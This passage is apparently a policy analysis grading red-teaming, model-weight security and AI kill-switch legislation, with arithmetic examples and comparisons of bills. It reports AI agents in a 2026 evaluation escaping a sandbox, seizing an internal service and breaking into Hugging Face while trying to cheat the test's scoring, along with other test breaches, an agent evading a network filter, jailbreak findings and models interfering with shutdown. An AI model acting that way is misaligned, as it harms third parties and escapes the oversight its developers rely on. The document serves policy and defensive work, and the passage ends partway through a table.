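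Outsiders have also found faults that developers missed. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's engineers at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but the testers combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

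Britain's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system it tested. But the effort needed had grown. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts took to break the safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. That measurement is more useful than a pass because a legislator can use it to judge roughly whom the safeguard will stop.

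These findings came from skilled people with good access, and a mandate guarantees neither the skill nor the access. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had three weeks to examine OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025, and warned that its results were preliminary. The same month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days for tests that had once taken months. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors and verifiers timely access to records, staff and systems, and would require verifiers to report any limits on their access, but it does not set a minimum time for testing before release.

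### When a test reached a real company

OpenAI tests how well its models can break into computer systems, partly to decide which safeguards they need. It switches off some safeguards for these tests, because otherwise it would measure the safeguards as well as the model. The tests run in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to be cut off from the company's other systems and the internet. In July 2026, AI agents in such a test escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

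OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, gives the following dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs start leaving each other messages on an internal service, and some reach the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After the service breaks down, responders find that agents had taken control of it, and shut it |
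| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 19 July | Another monitoring alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |
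| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

OpenAI got its first alert two weeks before the break-in began. It noticed that something was wrong eight days after the break-in started, and began containing it a day later. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who reconstructed the events from an OpenAI conference talk, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

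Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers online. At OpenAI's request, two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. On either account, the agents did damage while trying to score well.

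The investigation also shows how a developer can narrow an outside review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That excluded the 27 June decision not to stop the run and all of the detection and response, so the public has only OpenAI's own account of the parts in which people made the mistakes.

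Other tests went wrong in 2026. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Later that month, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

### A duty to test needs a duty to contain

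If a law requires developers to find out how dangerous a model is, it also requires them to create dangerous conditions, because a more realistic test gives the model more freedom. OpenAI's agents needed software packages and, for some tasks, a browser, so the company left limited connections open. Closing every connection might have contained the agents, but it could also have made them look less capable than they were.

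Judging by the timeline, a containment clause should require more than one barrier to isolate a test, since OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several controls that work independently. The developer should decide in advance what will stop a test and who has the authority to stop it. In July, the staff who knew about the agents' messages did not make clear to the leaders responsible for incidents how important the messages were, and OpenAI has since begun to write rules on escalation and decision rights. The developer should also have to show that it has closed a breach before it starts testing again. OpenAI resumed its evaluations two days after it found that agents had taken over an internal service, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

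Current laws do little of this. SB 53 counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so California probably could not have required a report of the July break-in on that ground. The FRONTIER Act would drop the injury condition and give developers 72 hours to report. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, cited that week's escape from a test environment as a reason for it. Yet the safety framework the bill requires must cover subjects such as protecting model weights and responding to incidents, but not isolating a model under test. One of the shutdown bills that followed would exclude incidents that occur during red-teaming, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out.

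A broad mandate could make the problem worse. OpenAI has a large security staff and still lost control of its test. If a law made dozens of smaller companies test their models for hacking ability with the safeguards off, some of them would do it less safely. The legislature could let these companies hand the most dangerous tests to a government laboratory or a specialist with a secure facility. It could still require the companies to red-team their products as customers will use them, with the safeguards on.

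### The case for requiring tests anyway

Defenders of red-teaming can point to serious faults that developers fixed because testers found them. A good example is Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. Sharma and colleagues (2025) report that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic revised it and invited the public to attack the new version. Within a week, four participants had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In a separate automated test, the filters cut the share of successful attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent.

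The public challenge found a weakness that 3,000 hours of earlier testing on a similar system had not, so passing a red-teaming test doesn't guarantee that a safeguard is secure. But the challenge also supports requiring such tests, because Anthropic learned of the flaw from people who were trying to help and found out how many hours of effort the safeguard could withstand.

Defenders of a red-teaming requirement can point to benefits even from the July incident. Agents in the tests found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI worked with its maker to check the fixes. OpenAI also learned that a research model it did not intend to release could work with copies of itself to attack a well-defended company. After the incident, it found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls.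 OpenAI was testing its own product, but the comparison required measuring the model with its safeguards off. The harm to Hugging Face is more a reason to contain such tests better than a reason not to run them.

The value of a red-teaming mandate also depends on what companies would do without one. Leading developers already test their models, because failures embarrass them and customers ask about testing. A mandate therefore adds most at companies that would otherwise skip testing, and at leading companies that would cut it short to meet a release date. No study has yet measured whether companies under a red-teaming duty cause less harm than companies without one.

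### Grades for finding faults and for certifying safety

| Question | Finding faults to fix | Certifying that a model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work in controlled tests? | Yes; skilled teams find faults in almost every system they attack | No; a clean result sets only a loose upper bound, and dependent trials loosen it further |
| Does it work in the field? | Several documented repairs, but no data on harm prevented | No evidence |
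| Does it withstand an opponent? | Not a developer that hires weak testers or narrows the scope | No; attackers adapt after the test |
| Does it carry over to new systems? | Partly; agents need new methods, and testing them can itself do harm | No; the result applies to one version of one model |
| Can an inspector verify it? | Time, access and repairs, yes; how hard the testers tried, only in part | No agreed pass mark |
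| Grade | Partly proven | Unproven |

The grades support requiring tests and rejecting any clause that lets a company sell or deploy a model because it "passed". They also fit the conclusion of Schuett and colleagues that the law should leave the choice of method open for now. Such a law can still require the developer to report how many people tested the model and for how long, what access they had, the most damaging attack they found, how long it took them to find it, and what the developer changed afterward. An inspector can compare these reports across companies and models. If an outside team breaks a safeguard in ten minutes that the company's own testers reported as unbroken after a month, the inspector also has reason to doubt the company's testers.

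## Judging a weight-security requirement

Red-teaming helps a developer repair a model's safeguards, but the repairs protect the public only while the developer controls every copy of the model. Weight-security rules are meant to preserve that control. Some of the methods they could require are decades old, and others don't exist yet.

### Why nobody can recall a stolen copy

Weights are a file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, and the developer may not notice. Even if the developer does notice, seizing a copy would not undo the theft, because the thief can make more copies and send them to other people. An order to shut the model down would not stop people from using those copies either.

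Running a stolen model is cheap compared with training one. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, training GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, two leading models of the time, cost a reported $78 million and nearly $200 million. Using such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also has to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but may be able to infer it from the weights. As *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes, the thief can then retrain the model to remove the refusals that the developer built in.

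RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In 2023 a language model that Meta had shared with approved researchers appeared online, and in 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. Because there are so few cases and a theft can't be undone, a legislature can't wait for accident statistics before it acts.

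### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, security firms and AI companies. It then defined five security levels, based on which attackers a developer at each level could probably withstand, and listed minimum measures for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker to withstand | Examples of the measures RAND adds |
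|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Regular software updates, a second check at login, access only for those who need it |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a managed system, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, approval by several people, a program against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
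| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, mathematical verification of key hardware, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

The definition of a level is a performance standard, while the list of measures specifies techniques. A company could adopt every measure on the level 3 list and still lose its weights to a criminal group, and another could keep its weights safe with different measures. RAND calls its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expects to correct them.

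A legislator would normally prefer the performance standard, but nobody can measure compliance with it well. Gekker and colleagues report that developers can hire testers to imitate criminals and some state-sponsored groups, but that no commercial service can fully imitate the best-resourced states. Several of these researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests, so they have an interest in a market for better ones. However, their finding also counts against the tests their company already sells.

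Attackers will also change. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources more dangerous. If so, a list of required security measures that would have stopped a criminal group in 2024 may not stop one in 2028. The duty to withstand criminal groups would still make sense, but meeting it would cost more.

### Ordinary practice and unfinished engineering

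The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2, which consist mostly of practices that banks, hospitals and software companies already use. They differed over details at level 3 and disagreed more fundamentally about levels 4 and 5. Some thought the level 3 list would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most.

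One advanced measure, confidential computing, had overwhelming support. The processor runs the model inside an isolated, encrypted area that even the machine's administrators can't read, and outsiders can verify which code it is running. In mid-2024, RAND judged that this would soon be feasible but was not ready for production.

According to Gekker and colleagues, by July 2026 major cloud providers and chipmakers offered the technology, and Microsoft was working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to use it for live services. But a substantial gap remained between demonstrations and production, there was no common way to check different makers' hardware, and most work covered running models rather than training them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adds that part of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and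 that commercial designs don't aim to withstand physical attacks. A more ambitious device, which would hold the weights and do all the computing inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, is probably several years from production.

Limits on outbound data need less new hardware. Weights are very large, reaching terabytes according to RAND, while text is small. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) justifies such limits by noting that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, no thief can have sent out more than that, whatever the method.

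Suppose the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and the limit on outgoing data is 10 gigabytes a day. Sending out a full copy would take 200 days, even if no customer received a reply in that time. A thief who could compress the weights would need somewhat less time. The same limit allows about 3.3 million customer replies a day at 3 kilobytes each. A popular service would need more, but if the developer can compress the text tenfold, the limit allows 33 million. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits can work without severe harm to legitimate users, and the answer depends largely on this arithmetic.

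An inspector can measure the data leaving a building, much like emissions from a chimney. A legislature could therefore require that a full copy of a model's weights take at least a set number of days to transfer out, and let the developer choose how to meet that limit. The limit wouldn't stop someone from carrying out a storage device, so the developer would need physical controls too.

RAND considered level 5 impossible in 2024. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of a standard for it, for a nonprofit task force that includes engineers from leading AI companies. The draft calls for a network with no outside connections, weights that stay in one facility, and two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites. The task force wants developers to have the option of reaching level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It doesn't know whether private companies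 can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether training spread over several sites would remain practical. A legislature that copied version 0.1 would write into law a draft that its drafters have asked others to correct.

### What the laws require

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a large developer's framework to cover how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, but it sets no minimum level of security. On a natural reading, the requirement includes the weights of models the company sells access to but has not published. The company may redact details to protect its security, though it must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years. Redaction is sensible because a public description of the defenses helps thieves, but it leaves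 the public unable to judge those defenses.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 went further by requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) by ARI, an advocacy group that favors stronger rules. The amended act follows California's model instead.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Under the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a signatory first sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand, including at least non-state outside groups and insiders. This minimum is close to RAND's level 3. The signatory then carries out listed measures, such as keeping a register of every device that holds weights,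 encrypting the weights and using confidential computing. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The duty doesn't apply if someone has already published the weights of a more capable model, because there is little left to protect.

The code combines a performance standard with a list of techniques, and lets the company substitute others. Its weakness is the same as RAND's, since officials have no agreed test of whether a substitute would stop an insider.

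The United States briefly tried to use export law to secure model weights. The Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models and set security conditions for storing them abroad. Companies that wanted general permission to build large data centers overseas also had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest ordinary baseline in the federal program that approves cloud services. RAND includes the same baseline in level 4. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule, so there is no evidence of whether its conditions worked.

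### How developers rate themselves

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put its own "ASL-3" security standard into effect with the release of Claude Opus 4. It reported more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and an early form of limit on outbound data. The standard targets sophisticated non-state attackers and excludes state programs aimed specifically at the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended a RAND level for each dangerous capability it tracks, but these levels are targets and don't show the company's current security. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, noted that the developers' actual levels are not public.

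*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria covering all of risk management, including security. The best policy scored 34 percent and the median was 18 percent. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it has promised.

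Outside auditors certify many technology companies against general security standards such as ISO 27001, but these certificates don't show which attackers a company could withstand. No developer appears to have published an independent assessment of its weight security on RAND's scale. Gekker and colleagues explain that a regulator could not easily order one because auditors have no agreed procedures, reliable tools don't exist for many dangers specific to AI, and nobody has shown that companies with good assessment scores suffer fewer incidents.

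### Passwords that expired every 90 days

For many years, security policies required people to change their passwords every 60 or 90 days, so that a stolen password would soon stop working. But people who know that a password will expire tend to pick a weaker one and then make small, predictable changes to it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended against routine changes in 2017. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) prohibit them for the systems they govern, and require a change only when there is evidence that the password was compromised.

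NIST's guidelines bind federal agencies, but other organizations had copied the old practice of regular password changes into contracts, audit checklists and industry rules, each of which had to be amended separately. The payment card industry's 2022 standard, issued five years after NIST changed its advice, still required passwords to be changed every 90 days where they were the only protection, unless the company continuously analyzed the risk to each account. An organization could therefore follow the best current advice and still fail an audit. RAND's level 1 refers only to "password best practices", which will stay current longer but gives an inspector less to check.

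### When the patched version lost its certificate

Federal agencies that protect data with encryption must use cryptographic modules (the software or hardware that does the encrypting) that NIST's program has validated under the FIPS 140 standard. As Vaughan (2024) points out in *The Brown M&M's of NIST 800-53*, NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unprotected. The rule has a good purpose, because buyers can't tell sound encryption from bad by looking.

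A certificate covers a particular version of a cryptographic module. If someone finds a serious flaw, the maker may fix it in a day, but the changed code may need a new validation. SafeLogic, which sells validated modules, says in *FedRAMP 20x Makes Cryptography Compliance Process Easier* that this could take another two years. Until then, the customer could run the fixed version and be out of compliance, or stay compliant by running a version known to be vulnerable.

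ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimated that the whole process took 18 to 30 months and cost more than $200,000, with nearly two years in the queue before review began. Lawlor (2025), who works at a testing laboratory, counted 236 modules in the program in September 2025 and only seven certificates issued in August and September. At that pace, clearing the queue would have taken more than five years.

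| Date | Attempted remedy or deadline |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | The program begins issuing interim certificates, valid for two years instead of five, after a less rigorous review |
| August 2024 | FedRAMP explains its plan to let cloud providers patch before revalidation |
| January 2025 | FedRAMP announces the approved policy |
| October 2025 | Program staff aim to cut the queue to six months by the end of the year and clear it by mid-2026 |
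| September 2026 | All certificates under the older version, FIPS 140-2, expire |
| January 2027 | FedRAMP's new rules on documenting modules become mandatory |

The interim certificates traded some assurance for speed. Lawlor reported that they didn't significantly shorten the process, but *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, by atsec, another testing laboratory, described the queue as much improved. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) also reported progress on the backlog. NIST's *Modules In Process List* still had modules on it in late November 2026.

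FedRAMP now generally prefers a patched module when a provider can't have one that is both validated and free of known flaws. But FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) excludes updates that add new algorithms, so a provider that wants a better encryption method must still wait for validation. The policy also applies only to cloud services in the federal program.

The draft standard for level 5 requires FIPS-validated encryption devices between sites. A law that adopted that clause would make compliance depend on the validation queue, and would need its own exception for urgent patches.

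### A baseline or a checklist

The argument for a fixed baseline is that companies are often breached because they neglected basic security. RAND describes a breach at the password manager LastPass that began on an employee's home computer, through a flaw whose fix had been available for more than two years. It also describes criminals who earned a reported $5.9 million between 2015 and 2018 by exploiting flaws made public between 2010 and 2012. Microsoft researchers reported in 2023 that a second check at login cut the risk of account takeover by about 99 percent among its business customers. Microsoft sells such checks, but RAND's experts independently included them in their lowest security level.

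A baseline also helps where the public bears the loss. RAND observes that companies left to define security for themselves do so in very different ways, which may be acceptable when they risk only their own money.

The drawback of a checklist is that staff start working to pass the audit. RAND sorts the ways of stealing weights into nine categories and warns that strength against one doesn't make up for weakness against another. Suppose each category carries an independent 2 percent chance of a theft in a year. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 percent. Eliminating the risk in one category lowers that to about 15 percent, while halving the risk in all nine lowers it to about 9 percent. A checklist that covers a few categories in great detail can therefore use up the security budget and leave most of the risk in place.

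### Grades for basic and advanced controls

| Question | Basic controls (levels 1 and 2) | Advanced controls (levels 4 and 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Do they work in controlled tests? | Yes, for long-established measures | Some components do; nobody has tested a complete system |
| Do they work in the field? | Yes in other industries; no published comparison of AI developers | Little evidence at the scale of a leading AI service |
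| Do they withstand an opponent? | Opportunists, yes; skilled groups, insiders and states, no | Experts disagree |
| Do they carry over to new systems? | Yes, because AI companies use ordinary accounts and servers | Uncertain; some depend on features of each new generation of chips |
| Can an inspector verify them? | Mostly, by checking settings and records | Outbound data can be metered; the rest has no agreed procedure |
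| Grade | Proven against opportunists; unproven against states | Unproven |

Level 3 can fairly be graded as partly proven. Banks and defense companies commonly restrict access and require approval by several people, but there is little public evidence on how well these measures work among researchers who use the weights every day.

The grades concern theft of weights, not the loss of a technical lead. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a rival can learn some of the methods behind a model from a short conversation. A legislature that wants to protect a national advantage would also need other measures.

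The evidence supports requiring the basic controls now, in terms of what they must do and without specific settings such as a number of days. For stronger attackers, the law can require the developer to name the attackers it intends to withstand and to show a regulator, in confidence, why its measures should be enough. The law should also require the developer to report any theft of weights, even if no one has been hurt, because the regulator may need to warn others before the thief uses the model.

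## Judging a full-shutdown requirement

A developer that controls every copy of a model can, in principle, switch it off. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to have this ability, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In 2026, after AI agents had broken out of several test environments, Newsom and members of Congress took up the idea again.

### California's first attempt

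According to LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a digest of SB 1047, the bill would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it started training a covered model. An early definition of full shutdown covered all copies and derived versions. Developers of open-weight models objected that they could not shut down copies they had already published. The legislature then narrowed the definition to stopping the model's training and stopping the operation of the model and its derived versions where the developer controls them.

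The amendment made compliance possible, but the duty no longer covered the copies that are hardest to stop. A developer could publish a model's weights, switch off its own servers and truthfully report a full shutdown while thousands of other people kept running the model. Publishing the weights would have made compliance easier, since fewer copies would remain under the developer's control.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction* reports that he wanted regulation based on "empirical evidence and science" and objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even basic functions, regardless of setting or risk. Neither reason is specific to the shutdown requirement. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no shutdown requirement.

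### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), presents it as a bill about systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The text, *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), selects systems by cost and revenue. It covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, the operator offers it to third parties, and the operator and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and would have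 to consider what the systems can do and how companies distribute their weights.

A covered company would have to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

1. Stop inference, so that the model produces no more output.
2. End users' access.
3. Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risky, unlawful or against the terms of service.
4. Shut the system down.

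The bill does not define the fourth item or distinguish it from the first. H.R. 9917 never mentions training, which SB 1047 expressly included, so a company might claim to have shut a system down while continuing to train the next version. All four items are functions, and the company may choose the equipment that performs them. But the bill sets no time limit for stopping the model.

The Secretary must also consider, but need not adopt, a graduated set of measures. A company might slow the system, cut its computing power, disable one capability, suspend the system, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. Graduated measures are useful because officials will rarely be certain that a danger is real. Suppose a day's outage costs customers $20 million and would prevent an incident costing $2 billion. Stopping the model is worthwhile if the chance of the incident is above 1 percent.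 If slowing the model costs only $2 million and prevents half of the harm, it is worthwhile above 0.2 percent. Companies can therefore act on much weaker evidence if they have a milder option than a full shutdown.

The bill would also let the Secretary order a company to act after determining that a covered incident has occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A covered incident is at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage from conduct nobody intended, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system concealing its capabilities or actions from monitoring, or a loss of control, which includes a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. A company that receives an order must preserve the weights and records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify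 compliance by audit, inspection or other means.

The company can petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order remains in force. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the petition fails. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for breaches of the bill in general and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine equals the daily income of a company that earns $7.3 billion a year from the system. A company that earned $50 billion a year from the system would lose about $137 million for each day it complied, so the fine alone might not persuade it. The Secretary could ask the attorney general to go to court, which would probably matter more.

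Two other provisions weaken the bill. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed in an emergency could argue that it had found a defect and fixed it in time. Because the 30 days start at discovery, a company can also avoid having to correct defects by never testing its switch. The deadlines are also in an odd order, since the binding rule is due 90 days after enactment and the department's voluntary standards for shutting a system down are due after 180 days. Companies could have to comply for three months before any official guidance described a good way to do so. The seat-belt interlock likewise became compulsory before anyone had tried it at length.

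The bill would probably not have applied to the July break-in that prompted it. It excludes red-teaming and other structured testing, and it covers only systems offered to third parties. Broadband Breakfast notes that the model was unreleased. A department lawyer might answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an escaped agent has left that environment. It is also unclear whether the bill covers an unreleased model if the company sells other covered systems. A drafter who wants to include such cases should say so, because the most capable models run inside a company for some time before customers can use them.

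### Who decides, and on what grounds

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, on the legal website Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that it is still dangerously unclear who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. Lawmakers have answered these questions differently.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would leave the decision to the companies. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology better first and that an open-ended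 mandate could reach search engines and medical software, such as programs that analyze prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, and Kennedy refused because another study would cause delay.

Thresholds like those in H.R. 9917 partly address Paul's objection. Few medical software companies earn $500 million from a model that cost $100 million to develop, so few would need a switch of their own. But if prescription software runs on a covered model, shutting down the model also stops the software, and the doctor needs another way to check the dose.

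The federal government has already caused one shutdown without a kill-switch law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for when to use it. H.R. 9917 would at least specify an incident, a proportionate response and an appeal, but it would not stop a future administration from using export controls instead if their conditions were easier to meet.

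California's new proposal would make companies responsible first for containing dangerous systems and give the state a reserve power to shut them down. Newsom's September executive order convened four outside experts, and the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists among its recommendations verified protocols for shutting models down and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains that the state would use this power when a company refused to act.

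According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control to issue an emergency order. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect before court review, but the developer could ask a judge for a temporary injunction. After each order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its guidance. California could therefore act before any harm occurred, while H.R. 9917 requires the Secretary to find that an incident has already happened.

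| Measure | Who can trigger it | What must stop | When | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developer | Training, the model and derived versions under the developer's control | Not tied to one kind of incident | Vetoed September 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developer; Secretary of Homeland Security by order | Inference, access, the system | Order only after a covered incident | In a House committee |
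| AI Emergency Button Act | Developer | Advanced models sold in the US | Left to the developer | Blocked on the fast track |
| California's recommendations | Developer first; state if it fails or refuses | Training, agents, access | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Not binding; no state power yet |

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected caucus chair on 18 November, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If it does not pass by then, it lapses in early January, and Democrats will have majorities in both chambers of the next Congress either way, according to Lau and colleagues. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan support for mandatory kill switches but considers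 the timing uncertain while a Republican is president. California could act sooner, since its legislators can introduce bills from 7 December and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports.

### What has to stop

A popular model runs as many separate copies, called instances, which serve different users at the same time from servers in several data centers. The stop button in Article 14 of the EU AI Act lets an overseer halt one system in use, but a full shutdown has to cover every instance and everything else in the table.

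| What has to stop | What stopping it takes | How familiar it is |
|---|---|---|
| Running instances | End the program on every server and send it no more requests | Routine for one service; little public evidence on stopping all of them at once |
| Users' access | Disable accounts and access keys | Routine |
| Training jobs | Save the model's current state and halt | Routine |
| Work that agents have started elsewhere | Cancel their logins, scripts and scheduled tasks | Tools exist; little public evidence |
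| Copies on others' machines | Get cloud companies and customers to act | Depends on contracts; impossible for published weights |
| Customers' reliance on the model | Switch to a backup, an earlier version or manual work | Largely untested for critical services |

Companies routinely suspend accounts, take servers out of service and pause training. Anthropic showed in June that a developer can withdraw models worldwide, and OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved in the July break-in. In both cases the company could take its time shutting down the last few machines.

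Agents are harder to stop than chatbots. Shutting down a chatbot's servers ends the conversation, but an agent may already have written a script, scheduled a transfer or started a second program that can run without the model. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article on military AI, gives the example of a logistics system whose operator suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a software agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service.

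Some commercial products try to solve this by cutting off the agent's permissions. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns. An operator can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this needs an independent test. Laboratory researchers have found that some models interfere with attempts to shut them down, so a switch should not run on any system the model can change.

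A chip could in theory provide such a switch. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, proposed AI chips that would run only with valid authorization, according to Axios. A chip would stop working if its license wasn't renewed, whoever owned it. This could shut down even open-weight copies running on new chips, but not those on the millions of chips already in use. It would also give whoever issued the licenses power over every lawful user.

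### Why detection matters more than the button

Suppose a developer is running 10,000 instances of an agent, and each takes one action a minute, such as sending a message or changing a file. Something goes wrong, and the developer orders a full shutdown. Within 5 minutes 99 percent of the instances stop, but the other 1 percent are on a partner's servers and take 2 hours to stop.

After the order, the 9,900 fast instances take up to 49,500 more actions (9,900 × 5) and the 100 slow ones take 12,000 (100 × 120), for a total of about 61,500. Before the order, all 10,000 instances together were taking 600,000 actions an hour.

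| Time between the fault and the order | Actions before the order | Actions after the order | Share that a perfect button would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 60,000 | 61,500 | 51% |
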